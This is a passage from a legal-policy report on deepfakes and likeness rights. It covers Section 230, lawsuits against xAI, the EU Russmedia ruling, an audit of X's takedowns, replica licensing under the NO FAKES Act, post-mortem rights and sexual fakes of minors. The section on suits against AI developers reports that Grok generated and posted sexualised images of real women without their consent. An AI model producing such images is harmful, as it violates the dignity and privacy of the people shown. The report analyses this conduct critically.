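Removing one copy of a fake leaves the others. Digital fingerprints can miss edited copies, as Li and colleagues note. Many fakes also circulate in private groups through disappearing messages that the victim never sees, according to Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*.

In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019), a case about insults against an Austrian politician, the EU's Court of Justice held that a national court may order a platform to remove posts identical to one found unlawful, and some equivalent ones, anywhere in the world. The politician's claim was not based on property rights. Worldwide orders put speech at risk because a judge in one country could decide what people see in another, though the risk is smaller for a sexual fake than for political satire.

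### Section 230 and its exception

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A woman who appears in a defamatory Facebook video can sue whoever posted it, but usually not Facebook, even if Facebook ignored her complaints. The protection does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property", which is one reason platforms respond to copyright notices.

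It is less clear whether the exception covers the right of publicity, which comes from state law. *Third Circuit Says Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Publicity Rights Claims* (2021), on Eric Goldman's blog, contrasts the two main decisions. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the federal appeals court for the western states held that "intellectual property" meant only federal intellectual property, because websites would otherwise face a different law in each state. On that view, publicity claims against platforms fail.

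In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the appeals court in Philadelphia disagreed by two votes to one and let Hepp's claim against Facebook continue. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Third Circuit Finds No Section 230 Immunity* sets out the majority's reasons. The exception does not mention federal law, and Congress referred to state law elsewhere in Section 230 when it meant to. Facebook had argued that liability would disrupt the free market that Section 230 was meant to preserve, but the judges thought state property laws could help markets work, and they had received no evidence that differing state laws caused trouble.

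*Analyzing the Circuit Split over CDA Section 230(e)(2)* (2023) notes that two lower courts had already read the exception this way. One of the cases, *Doe v. Friendfinder* (2008), resembles Case A. Someone had posted a false sexual profile on an adult dating site, and acquaintances took it to describe a real woman. The judge dismissed her other privacy claims against the site but allowed her publicity claim. All the claims concerned the same woman and profile, so the decision is good evidence that classifying a right as intellectual property can determine whether a platform is liable.

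The victim in Case A might still struggle to use *Hepp*. The newsreader had complained that the advert exploited her commercial reputation, and the majority relied on the commercial character of Pennsylvania's law. The majority left open whether other states' publicity laws count as intellectual property. The actor in Case B has a more obviously commercial claim and might be able to sue the platform that ran the advert as well as the advertiser. Both would do worse in California, where *CCBill* still applies and several large platforms have their headquarters.

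The NO FAKES Act would end the dispute for digital replicas by creating a federal right that the bill classifies as intellectual property. Congress could achieve much the same result without the property label by adding another exception to Section 230, as it did in 2018 when it removed some of the protection for sites that facilitate sex trafficking. The Take It Down Act also imposes a removal duty without treating a likeness as property, though its relationship with Section 230 is unclear.

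### Suits against AI developers

On 2 January 2026 a South Carolina woman posted a picture of herself, fully clothed, on X. The next day she found that Grok had posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini, according to *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026). She sued xAI on 23 January as Jane Doe, on behalf of everyone whom Grok had sexualised without consent. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* lists her claims, which include product defects, negligence, defamation, emotional distress, appropriation of likeness and violation of California's publicity statute, among others.

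Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, had sued xAI in New York eight days earlier. Her lawyers argue that Section 230 does not protect the company because an image "generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation", The Verge Today reports. Grok makes a new picture and posts it from its own account, whereas an ordinary platform stores a picture that a user made.

xAI can reply that users choose the photograph and tell Grok what to do with it. In July 2026 it sued a user itself, a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that other claimants were arguing the opposite, that responsibility lies with xAI. The claimants have the better argument on the wording of Section 230, because a user who types "put her in a bikini" has not supplied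 the image that causes the harm. It is unconfirmed whether any court has decided the point for Grok.

If the claimants are right, they do not need the intellectual property exception. They can sue for emotional distress or a defective product, as they could any other manufacturer. A property claim would help them only if a court decided that the images came from users.

Doe's claim under California's publicity statute could even be one of her harder ones. The statute covers uses of a likeness on products or to advertise or sell something, whereas Grok altered her photograph at a stranger's request. Later victims might have a stronger argument, because X had by then made the feature a benefit for paying users. The NO FAKES Act would not require a sale, and its protection for general-purpose tools concerns replicas that other people publish, so it might not cover images that Grok itself posts.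 But a claimant would still have to prove that xAI knew the image was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out, which would be difficult when a program answers requests automatically.

So far the parties have mostly fought over procedure. By the end of July a judge had allowed the women in the California case to keep their names secret (Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). By late September a court had also refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

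KQED reports a dispute over whether xAI's terms of service bound the claimants. The claimants said xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up pages, and that one claimant had joined in 2009 under terms that did not bind users to later changes. Someone who has never used X could not have accepted its terms, but people who post their own photographs there usually have accounts. xAI countersued St. Clair in another federal court on the day she filed, according to Newsday, leaving her with two lawsuits at once, which most private individuals could not afford.

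### Russmedia and platform duties in Europe

An unidentified person posted an advert on a Romanian online marketplace falsely claiming that a woman offered sexual services, and included her photographs and telephone number. The operator, Russmedia, deleted the advert about an hour after she complained, but other websites had already copied it, according to Mondaq's *CJEU’s Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR*. Removing it that quickly would normally protect a host from liability under EU law.

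The EU's Court of Justice held on 2 December 2025 that prompt removal was not enough. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), a press release, the court explained that the marketplace was responsible under the GDPR for personal data in its adverts. Before publishing an advert, it has to:

- identify whether the advert contains sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life
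- check whether the advertiser is the person shown
- if not, check that the person shown has explicitly consented
- refuse to publish without that consent, unless another GDPR exception applies

Russmedia could not avoid these duties by relying on the protection for hosts or on the rule against making platforms monitor everything users post. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, notes that both rules are now in the Digital Services Act, which cannot override the GDPR either.

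The ruling gave the Romanian woman more protection than the NO FAKES Act would give an American. It required the marketplace to check for consent before the advert appeared, whereas the Act would let a platform publish first and wait for a notice. Rights under the GDPR are personal and cannot be sold, so the ruling is strong evidence against the view that only property rights can make platforms act.

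The ruling's reach is uncertain. In *CJEU’s Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR*, Greenberg Traurig describes it as a consistent application of established principles, but says it has large consequences for sites that host users' content. Taylor Wessing thinks a platform that exerts enough control over users' content can share responsibility for the personal data in it. X and Instagram could argue that they have less control over posts than a marketplace has over its advertisements, and that checking every post is impossible.

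If courts extended the duty to social networks, the account holder in Case A would have to prove consent before the image appeared. The actor in Case B would gain little, because an advert read in someone's voice does not usually reveal sensitive data. Case C is worrying because the GDPR also treats political opinions as sensitive, so a cautious platform might demand the minister's consent to a satirical speech.

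### The 2024 audit of X

Li and colleagues tested how X responded to two kinds of complaint about the same images. They used AI to create nude pictures of five fictional women, then ran facial-recognition and reverse-image searches to make sure the pictures did not resemble anyone real. Ten new accounts each posted all five pictures, for 50 posts in total. The researchers posed as the women shown and reported half of the posts as copyright infringement and half as non-consensual nudity, then waited three weeks.

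| | Copyright reports | Nudity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Images reported | 25 | 25 |
| Images removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | None removed |
| Action against the accounts that posted them | All five temporarily suspended | None |
| Average views per post | 7.4 | 9.1 |
| Extra information the form required | Street address, link to the original, legal declaration | Official identification |

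The researchers conclude that X acts when a law requires it to, but not when only its own policy does. X handled the reports in batches, so the 25 decisions in each group were not fully independent, but the difference is still too large to be due to chance. Legal pressure may not have been the only cause. The copyright message was longer, because a short version had failed in an earlier trial, and the two forms asked for different evidence. The nudity form asked for official identification, which is hard to provide for fictional women.

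The audit also raises doubts about the copyright procedure. American copyright law probably does not protect AI-generated pictures, and the supposed owners did not exist, yet X removed every picture reported for copyright infringement. The fast removals therefore show that X readily obeyed copyright notices, but not that it judged them accurately. Someone could have used the same procedure to suppress a lawful image. X also gives a copyright complainant's name and address to the user who posted the image, which could be dangerous for a woman whose former partner made the fake.

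In another trial, the researchers reported one copy of a picture, and X left an identical copy online even when the same account had posted both. A victim had to find and report each copy separately.

The study covered one company over one short period and used only pictures of young white women. The accounts had few followers, so the study cannot show how X would respond to a fake that thousands of people were sharing. It also predates the Take It Down Act, which gave complaints about intimate images the legal force the researchers thought was missing.

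### What researchers have measured since May 2026

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of removals since the 48-hour duty began on 19 May 2026. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, checked the complaint forms of 16 apps and platforms three times that month. By 19 May it had found a way to report sexual fakes on all of them except Apple's App Store. Several forms were hard to find, and Bluesky did not appear to accept reports from people without an account.

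Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) reports that the major platforms have all set up removal procedures, but that advocates still cannot see how the companies decide what to remove. Having a removal request form does not prove that a platform removes anything. Publishing the number of requests, removals and refusals would help to answer both the complaint that platforms leave abuse online and the opposite complaint that they delete lawful images without reviewing them.

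Qiwei Li, the audit's lead author, expects the new duty to make platforms respond better but worries about what else they might remove. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026), Li adds that survivors must still search for the images, report them and start again when they reappear on another site. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that she expects uneven enforcement, with little pressure on platforms close to the US administration, particularly X.

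Sites devoted to sexual fakes may respond to legal pressure differently from large companies. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026), by Cuevas and Ribeiro, examined three forums where people make these images. According to a summary by Fontana and colleagues, new American regulation did not suppress activity there. The forum study appeared in February, before the removal duty applied, so it does not measure whether the duty works. Researchers could test that by repeating the 2024 audit with a third group of images, reported under the Take It Down Act.

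## Licences, transfers and control after death

A lawsuit or takedown notice succeeds only if the person shown had not agreed to the fake. As licences for voices and faces become common, more disputes will depend on what somebody signed years earlier. A tradable right gives performers something to sell, but a broad enough contract can let somebody else decide how their faces and voices are used.

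### Permission on paper

Suppose a young singer's management contract lets the company approve digital versions of her voice. Five years later the company licenses an advert in which she seems to praise a drink she has never tasted. She did not choose the advert, and it misleads listeners as much as an unauthorised fake would, but she may have no claim because the company was entitled to agree to it. Rothman calls such fakes deceptively authorised. In the volume by Binker Cosen and colleagues, she argues that recent bills could make them more common, because the bills encourage a market in replicas without requiring the person's knowing approval.

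The risk is greatest where people can sell the right outright, as in Tennessee. Rothman worries particularly about children, student-athletes, models and aspiring performers, but also about ordinary users of social networks. X's terms let the company adapt, modify and transform whatever users upload, and Instagram's let it make "derivative works". Services need some such permission even to resize a photograph for a phone screen. It is uncertain whether a court would interpret those terms as covering a synthetic video of the user. The terms could hardly bind other people in a group photograph who did not upload it.

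Old contracts cause similar problems. In *Ahn v. Midway* (1997), martial artists who had performed for one video game could not stop the company from reusing the recordings in another version, because the company owned the copyright. In 2010, the rock band No Doubt challenged an Activision game that let players make digital versions of its members sing other artists' songs. The court let the publicity claim proceed because the band's contract did not cover that use.

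None of this shows that licensing itself is harmful. The actor Michael Caine has agreed to let ElevenLabs clone his voice. The singer Charlie Puth and at least eight other artists let YouTube test a tool that generates new songs in their voices. Those singers cannot have approved every song in advance, yet Rothman counts the tool as properly authorised, so her test cannot require approval of every clip. It seems to require that people understand what kind of use they are allowing, which the law can try to ensure by regulating licences.

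### What a licence would have to say

Under the text of the NO FAKES Act that the U.S. Senate printed in June 2026, a living adult could license a digital replica for no more than ten years. The licence would have to be in writing and contain a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. Stricter limits would apply to minors.

The committee also addressed one of Rothman's objections. She had criticised the 2025 bill for letting an "authorized representative" sign a licence without consulting the person shown, and the text introduced in 2026 still allowed this. The amended version requires the person shown, if a living adult, to sign personally. Read literally, this would also stop an exclusive licensee from granting a sublicence without that person's signature, since a sublicence is also a licence.

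The bill has other weaknesses. It does not define "reasonably specific", and Rothman asks whether "in audio-visual works" would be enough. If so, the requirement would achieve very little. The bill does not let people end a licence early because they regret it, whereas China's code allows this if they have a good reason. The bill also does not stop a company from asking for another ten years when the first licence runs out.

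The signature rule may do little to limit licences granted through terms of service, because American law generally accepts electronic signatures and the bill requires a physical one only for counter-notices. The description rule could limit them more, since a social network's general permission to "modify" uploads would probably not satisfy it. But a term allowing the network to generate adverts that show users with products they have liked might be specific enough, even if few users read it.

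California and New York have laws on replica contracts that already apply. California's, which legislators passed in 2024 as AB 2602, covers contracts for personal or professional services. It makes a replica clause unenforceable only if all of these are true:

- the replica would do work that the person would otherwise have done in person
- the clause does not reasonably describe the intended uses
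- the person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union agreement that expressly covers replicas

New York's law follows the same pattern. A clause is unenforceable only if it fails on every point, so it can be enforceable if either it is precise or the performer had a lawyer. California also excuses a missing description if the use fits the contract and the fundamental character of the original recording.

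| | NO FAKES Act (bill) | California and New York laws |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements covered | Any licence for a digital replica | Contracts for services in which a replica replaces the person's own work |
| Longest licence from a living adult | 10 years | No limit |
| Description of uses | Required, except under some union agreements | Not essential if the person had a suitable lawyer or union agreement |
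| Effect of a union agreement on replicas | Removes the bill's limits on length and wording | Can make a vague clause enforceable |

The union exceptions rest on the assumption that a union will bargain for better protection than the statute provides. This is reasonable for film actors, since SAG-AFTRA has gone on strike over replicas. But the federal exception applies to any collective agreement that "addresses digital replicas", so even a weak agreement could qualify. Rothman objects that California's law lets a union agree to replicas of a member without consulting that member.

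### Two contract clauses compared

Suppose the company in Case B had offered the actor a contract instead of secretly cloning the voice. A clause might let the company "use a synthetic copy of the actor's voice to narrate three radio adverts for its 2027 mattress range, until 31 December 2027". If the actor signed it, the clause would satisfy the federal bill. It would also be enforceable in California and New York, even if the actor had no lawyer, because it describes the use. The company could not use the clone in a fourth advert or a political message.

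Another clause might let the company "use the actor's voice, real or simulated, for any purpose, in any medium, for ever". The federal bill would treat this as an invalid licence for a replica because it describes no particular use. The missing time limit alone would only have shortened the licence to ten years. In California and New York, the actor could generally avoid the clause for replica work, but only if they had negotiated alone. If a lawyer had negotiated the replica rights and the actor had signed clear terms, the clause could stand. A lawyer ought to object to it, but an unknown actor may need the job too badly to refuse.

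Better drafting does not stop a company from ignoring a contract. The actors in *Lehrman v. Lovo* say they allowed their voices to be used only for research, and they still had to sue. Two other voice actors sued ElevenLabs in 2024, and the case settled in November 2025 without a ruling.

### Why withdrawing consent is difficult

Licences traditionally covered a finished object such as a photograph, whereas a trained voice model can keep producing new speech without the speaker. To demonstrate this, Binker Cosen arranged for her phone to ring during her talk at the Columbia symposium and let a digital replica take over. She had built it cheaply in a few days without specialist knowledge.

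Her article examines what happens to consent after someone signs up for such a service. Some companies are careful to get consent at the start. Synthesia, which makes video presenters from footage of real people, requires those people to consent in a live recording. But companies often also ask to use people's recordings to improve their other models. A woman who has lost her speech to illness might want to keep her cloned voice while withdrawing that wider permission. Some services claim to allow this, while others would make her give up the voice altogether.

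If she leaves, the company may delete her voice model, but the effects of her recordings on any larger model are harder to remove because they are spread across that model's internal settings. She cannot inspect the company's computers to find out what remains. A lawsuit might give her access to internal records, but she would usually first have to persuade a judge not to dismiss the case, and she might need those records to do it.

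Leaving a platform can also be difficult. Users can normally export finished clips but not the model, so they have to build a new replica elsewhere. Someone who can no longer speak may have few recordings to build it from. The original platform can raise its prices or restrict what the replica may say. Binker Cosen concludes that control gradually moves from the user to the platform, even when the user created the replica willingly and nobody has misused it.

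She does not show that companies regularly keep models they have promised to delete. Her evidence is mainly the companies' terms and research on privacy policies. Still, users' inability to check is a serious problem for anyone who relies on revocable consent, including supporters of the GDPR, because a legal right to withdraw is less useful if nobody can tell whether the company has complied.

The NO FAKES Act would not require a company to delete a model when the licence ends. It would also let people keep using a replica that is already part of a recording, film or image, as long as they follow the terms of the expired licence. This is sensible for films, because a studio could otherwise not show them after ten years. The exception seems to cover finished works but not a model's new output, so it would not let the studio generate a sequel. Rothman fears that companies will reuse old replicas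 anyway, because copyright law lets the owner of a film make new works from it.

### Sora's likeness feature

OpenAI tried to give people control through the design of an app. Users of its video generator Sora 2, released in September 2025, could scan their faces and produce realistic videos of themselves. iAfrica reports that they could also let other people use the scans, which OpenAI renamed from "cameos" to "characters" after losing a court fight with a company called Cameo. OpenAI said in *Launching Sora responsibly* that it aimed to put users "in control of your likeness end-to-end".

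OpenAI later allowed a looser form of consent. According to its *Creating with Sora safely*, users could turn uploaded photographs of friends and relatives into videos after declaring that those people had agreed. OpenAI applied stricter content rules to these videos but did not require the people shown to confirm their consent. Under the NO FAKES Act, a user's declaration would not be a valid licence, because the person shown would not have signed it. That person could send a notice after a video appeared on a platform, but others might already have copied it.

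Sora did not last long enough to show how well its controls worked. Downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November 2025, and in March 2026 OpenAI announced it would close the app. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to narrow its focus and free scarce computing power, so objections to fakes do not appear to have been the main reason. OpenAI closed the app and website on 26 April and scheduled its service for outside developers to end on 24 September.

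OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* says the company will permanently delete any data associated with a person's use of Sora after any final export period. That should include the face scans, but users have to trust the company, as Binker Cosen warned. Deletion from OpenAI's servers will not remove videos that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. Users lost the controls they relied on when Sora was discontinued, but a legal right would still let them object to those videos.

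### How long rights last after death

Personality rights laws differ much more for the dead than for the living. The NO FAKES Act would give everyone's heirs ten years of protection. They could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, by filing a notice with the Copyright Office and showing authorised public use of the person's voice or likeness during the previous two years.

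The committee made renewal much easier for entertainers' heirs by adding that a recording or film on sale counts as public use. A singer's family could renew the right twelve times just because her songs were still on streaming services, while an accountant's family would probably lose it after ten years. The bill therefore favours commercially successful people more after death than during life.

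California protects a person's identity for 70 years after death, but only if it had commercial value when the person died. The state's older law exempted films and other audiovisual works, but legislators removed that exemption for digital replicas. New York's rule on digital replicas lasts 40 years after death and covers only performers who lived in the state when they died. It no longer requires deception. Neither state's law would help the family of an accountant whose identity had no commercial value.

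| Law | Whose likeness it protects | Longest term after death | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act (bill) | Everyone's | 70 years | Renewal after 10 years, then every 5 |
| Danish drafts | Everyone's | 50 years, counted from the end of the year of death | People could mistake the imitation for a real recording |
| California | People with commercial value at death | 70 years | Heirs must register before they can recover damages |
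| New York, for replicas | Performers who lived in the state | 40 years | The performer died after the law took effect in 2021 |

The federal bill would let heirs sell the right or license it. A licence from them would need a specific description of the uses but would have no ten-year limit. Because the right can be sold, a company could buy the rights to many dead actors' likenesses and decide for decades what films they appear in. ElevenLabs already has permission to offer cloned voices of Judy Garland, John Wayne and Mark Twain, among others. Twain died in 1910, so under the bill's 70-year limit nobody would need permission to imitate him.

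### The videos of Martin Luther King Jr.

In 2025, users of OpenAI's video app Sora made videos of the civil rights leader Martin Luther King Jr. that the company called "disrespectful depictions". CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* reports that OpenAI temporarily blocked people from using his likeness. NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) adds that OpenAI acted on videos of King and the children's television host Mister Rogers only after estates and an actors' union protested. Sora's consent feature could not have protected either man, because dead people cannot scan their faces or refuse permission.

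One argument for giving heirs control is that somebody has to be able to object to how a dead person's likeness is used. Relatives may also be distressed to see a parent made to say ridiculous things. Rothman adds the interests of living people who worry about what others will do with their likenesses after they die. These interests do not depend on fame, so California's and New York's limits are hard to defend as protection for dignity.

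Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate already had some legal support from a 1982 dispute over plastic busts of him, in which Georgia's Supreme Court held that the right of publicity passes to heirs even if the person never used it commercially. That precedent is most useful against merchandise and adverts, but many Sora users were only making joke videos of King. The NO FAKES Act would apply even if nothing was sold. Because King died in April 1968, his estate would have to register within 90 days of the Act taking effect, and his protection would end by April 2038. Recordings of his speeches that are still on sale would probably satisfy the Act's public-use rule.

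The argument against giving heirs control is that they may not want what the dead person would have wanted. In 2018 a company that manages Martin Luther King Jr.'s intellectual property let the carmaker Ram use one of his sermons in a Super Bowl advert. Critics pointed out that in the same sermon King had warned about advertisers who persuade people to buy cars they cannot afford. An advert using a synthetic King could go further and make him endorse a car in words he never spoke, and the estate's permission would make it lawful. Heirs can also disagree with one another or sell the right to someone who never knew the dead person. King is also a major figure in American history, so a veto over how people portray him affects teachers and film-makers. The bill's exceptions for satire and historical works would protect some of them.

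A narrower right would answer many of these objections. The law could let close relatives stop degrading or deceptive fakes for a limited time without giving them a right they could sell. Germany similarly requires relatives' consent to publish a person's picture in the ten years after death. The law could also make heirs follow the dead person's known wishes, as German judges did in the case of Marlene Dietrich's daughter. Rothman supports following those wishes in some circumstances. People can state their wishes in advance, as the actor Robin Williams, who died in 2014, did when he restricted the use of his likeness for 25 years. The NO FAKES Act would let people choose in their wills who inherits the right, but it does not expressly let them forbid replicas altogether.

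## Children and teenagers

Classmates and strangers make sexual fakes of children, and adults, usually parents, license children's faces or put them in videos. The criminal law on child sexual abuse generally protects children against sexual fakes better than a likeness right would. Licensing is harder to regulate, because the parent who would normally enforce a child's right may be the person who signed it away.

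### How common sexual fakes of minors are

UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries, including Brazil, Mexico, Pakistan and Serbia, had their pictures turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year. Researchers surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country, and UNICEF scaled up the answers using population figures and rates of internet use. In some countries the rate was one child in 25, or roughly 40 of the children surveyed there. The surveys ended in early 2025, according to UNICEF Innocenti's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026), so they predate some of the tools now in use.

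Two later surveys questioned teenagers in richer countries. They are *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), by Thorn, an American nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, and *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (2026), by Cubitt, Logos and colleagues.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn | 657 Americans aged 13 to 17, late 2025 | "has anyone ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of you?" | 4% said yes |
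| Cubitt and colleagues | 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18, March and April 2026 | Whether anyone had shared sexual images of them without consent before they turned 18, and if so whether AI was involved | 6.4% said yes, and 26% of those said AI was involved |

Multiplying the two Australian percentages gives about 1.7% of everyone surveyed. This only approximates the share who were deepfake victims, because the question about AI also mentioned altered voices and chatbots, and the survey counted respondents who did not know whether AI was involved as a no. Both surveys probably miss some victims, since teenagers cannot report a fake they do not know about. Thorn's respondents came from an opt-in panel and took part through their parents, which may have excluded some of the children with the least support at home. In an earlier Thorn survey, *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), 6% of teenagers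 said they had been victims. The difference between 6% and 4% is small enough that it could be due to chance.

In these surveys, boys reported at least as much abuse as girls, although websites that host sexual fakes overwhelmingly show women. In Thorn's survey, 5% of boys and 2% of girls said somebody had made deepfake nudes of them. Cubitt and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted abuse disproportionately targeted boys. Their figures support this for sexual approaches by adults, but barely for shared images. Among teenagers whose images somebody had shared, 37.5% of boys and 19.7% of girls said AI was involved. But more girls had had images shared, so the AI cases amount to about 1.9% of all boys surveyed and 1.5% of all girls. Blackmailers who demand money over sexual images mostly target boys, which may explain part of the pattern.

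Estimates of how many teenagers make such images vary even more. In Thorn's survey, 2% of respondents said they had made a deepfake nude of someone else. The advocacy group Common Sense Media surveyed 1,314 American teenagers and found that 11% of boys and 4% of girls had made AI pornography, according to *New survey highlights teen struggles with AI-generated sexually explicit material* by the California School Boards Association (CSBA). The second survey's question was broader, since AI pornography can show the maker or no real person. But Fowler reports in *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* that nearly one in five had made it or knew someone who had, and that nearly two-thirds of that group said the images involved people they knew personally.

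Many young victims do not ask an adult for help. Cubitt and colleagues found that more than a third of those who had experienced any online sexual abuse, with or without AI, had told no other person. More had told a chatbot than had told police, teachers or other authorities, so a remedy that starts with a parent hiring a lawyer will miss many of them.

### Child sexual abuse law

American federal law treats a sexual picture of a real child differently from one of an invented child. If someone alters a photograph so that an identifiable child appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct, the image is child pornography, whatever software they used. Prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone abused the child or that viewers thought the picture was real. If the person in Case A were 15, the "made with AI" caption would not be a defence.

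In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-made sexual images of non-existent children but left in place the rule on altered photographs of real children. Congress responded in 2003 with new provisions, including a ban on obscene images of minors that applies even if the child does not exist. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin held that the Constitution protects people who possess such images at home, but allowed charges of making and distributing them to proceed. Prosecutors appealed, and the outcome is unconfirmed. The dispute does not affect a girl whose classmate has made a sexual fake of her, because she is a real, identifiable child.

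English law largely avoids this distinction, since it has treated realistic "pseudo-photographs" of children like photographs since the 1990s. Internet Matters, a British online-safety organisation, pointed out that the AI models used to make them were still legal. KSL reported in February 2026, in *UNICEF calls for criminalization of AI content depicting child sex abuse*, that Britain planned to outlaw such tools. It is unconfirmed whether that ban is in force.

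Laws against child sexual abuse images usually get images removed faster than a likeness right could, because a moderator does not have to consider whether the child consented or whether the picture is satire. American platforms must report apparent child sexual abuse images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children when they learn of them. Knowingly keeping the images is a crime, and Section 230 does not protect platforms from federal criminal law. Victims can also request removal under the Take It Down Act, which gives platforms 48 hours to comply.

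The clearinghouse runs a free service that is also called Take It Down. A child can use it anonymously and without a parent. They create a digital fingerprint of the picture on their own phone and send only the fingerprint, which participating platforms use to look for matches. The service suits a teenager who sent a real nude and still has the file. It is less useful to the victim of a fake, who may have heard about the picture but never had a copy.

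Child victims can already recover far more than the $5,000 that the NO FAKES Act would guarantee them against an individual. In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), a lawyer altered stock photographs of two girls into sexual images to use as exhibits in court. A federal appeals court upheld awards of $150,000 to each girl, the minimum under a statute for victims of child sexual abuse offences.

The main gap is in the definition of sexually explicit conduct, which covers a lascivious display of the genitals but not every nude picture. A fake that shows a girl topless may fall outside it, although the Take It Down Act would probably apply. A likeness right would help with such a picture, and with Grok's bikini images, because it does not depend on how much of the body is visible.

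### A Louisiana school case

On 26 August 2025, girls at a middle school in Thibodaux, Louisiana, told a guidance counsellor that boys were sharing AI-generated nudes of them. A sheriff's deputy assigned to the school looked for the pictures online and found nothing. The boys were using Snapchat, which deletes most messages once people have viewed them. The principal doubted that the pictures existed.

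On the bus home that afternoon, a 13-year-old girl saw a boy showing one of the pictures to a friend, and she hit him. The school expelled her and sent her to an alternative school. Her lawyers say the school did not discipline the boy she and her friends suspected.

Investigators eventually found fakes of eight pupils and two adults. The sheriff's office charged one boy with ten counts under a new Louisiana law on sharing AI-generated images, and charged a second boy in December. It did not charge the girl. In November, after she had missed more than ten weeks, the school board let her return on probation, which kept her out of sports and dances until late January. The outcome of the boys' cases is unconfirmed.

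A property right in her likeness would not have helped the girl that day. A NO FAKES notice must identify where the pictures are, and she could not have done that because they kept disappearing. She needed an adult to believe her and ask the police to secure the boys' phones. Criminal charges came only after the school had punished a victim.

### When the maker is also a child

School discipline is usually the quickest response. In March 2024 a school district in Beverly Hills, California, expelled five pupils within weeks of discovering fake nudes of 16 classmates. American public schools have less authority over what pupils post from home, but the Supreme Court suggested in *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021) that they can still act against serious bullying or harassment of particular people. Expelling a pupil doesn't delete the pictures, however, and the pupil may take them to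 another school. The California School Boards Association passes on advice that schools should support the pupils shown in the images and hold the makers to account, but handle the two separately.

Suing a child is legally possible but rarely worthwhile. The NO FAKES Act makes no exception for young defendants. A 14-year-old who posted one fake of each of eight classmates would owe them at least $40,000 in total, plus their legal fees. He could not pay, and his parents would not automatically be liable. State laws often cap what parents owe for a child's deliberate wrongdoing, unless the parents were themselves negligent. A court order to delete the pictures and stay away from the victims would probably be more useful.

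Prosecutors can charge minors under child sexual abuse laws, which legislators wrote mainly for adult offenders. In December 2024, prosecutors in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, charged two boys in juvenile court with sexual abuse of children and other offences over fakes of about 60 girls, most of them from one private school. An adult convicted in federal court of distributing child sexual abuse images faces at least five years in prison. Juvenile courts have milder options, such as probation and treatment, though some states can place young offenders on a sex-offender register.

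Prosecution seems reasonable for someone who targets dozens of people or keeps going after a warning, but it is harder to justify for a 13-year-old who makes one picture and deletes it when told to. Some teenagers do not understand the harm. In the Common Sense survey, 23% of those who had seen AI pornography thought AI nudes were less harmful than real ones "because no one gets hurt".

Victims and their friends can break the same laws by saving a screenshot as evidence, because the screenshot is itself an illegal image. American federal law gives a defence to people who have fewer than three such images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police, but few teenagers are likely to know this.

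### Shields v. Gross

In 1975 Garry Gross photographed Brooke Shields, then a ten-year-old model, nude for a book financed by Playboy Press. The fee was $450, and her mother signed two consent forms that let Gross publish the pictures "for any purpose whatsoever". In 1980 Shields learned that a French magazine had printed some of them, and she tried to buy the negatives. She sued the following year to stop Gross using the pictures again.

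In *Shields v. Gross* (1983), New York's highest court ruled 4–3 against Brooke Shields. Under the common law, people could generally cancel contracts made by them or for them when they were children. But the state's 1903 privacy statute had created a new right and specified that a parent could consent for a child. Judge Simons concluded that the parent's consent therefore bound the child permanently.

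Shields also argued that the contract needed a judge's approval under New York's procedure for child performers. Simons replied that the procedure did not cover models, who went from one short job to the next for fees too small to justify going to court. He thought the legislature could reasonably rely on parents to decide what was best for their children, and said that a parent who wanted limits should write them into the consent. Jasen, dissenting in *Shields v. Gross*, objected that Shields, by then 17, only wanted to stop future uses of the pictures. He thought the state's duty to protect children should come before any concern for trade.

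Jasen had the better argument about fairness, since Gross could have kept whatever he had already earned. The majority's reading of the statute is easier to defend, and only the legislature could fix the problem. Jefferson's *Mother Knows Best* (1984) suggested changes to the law soon afterwards. But the statute's criminal provision, *Right of privacy* (New York State Senate, 2024), still lets a parent or guardian consent for a minor, and now also covers the child's likeness and voice.

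The forms also let Gross publish pictures in which Shields was "distorted in character, or form". In 1975 that presumably meant retouching or unusual printing. A company holding such a form today might argue that it covers a synthetic video.

### Licensing a child's replica under the NO FAKES Act

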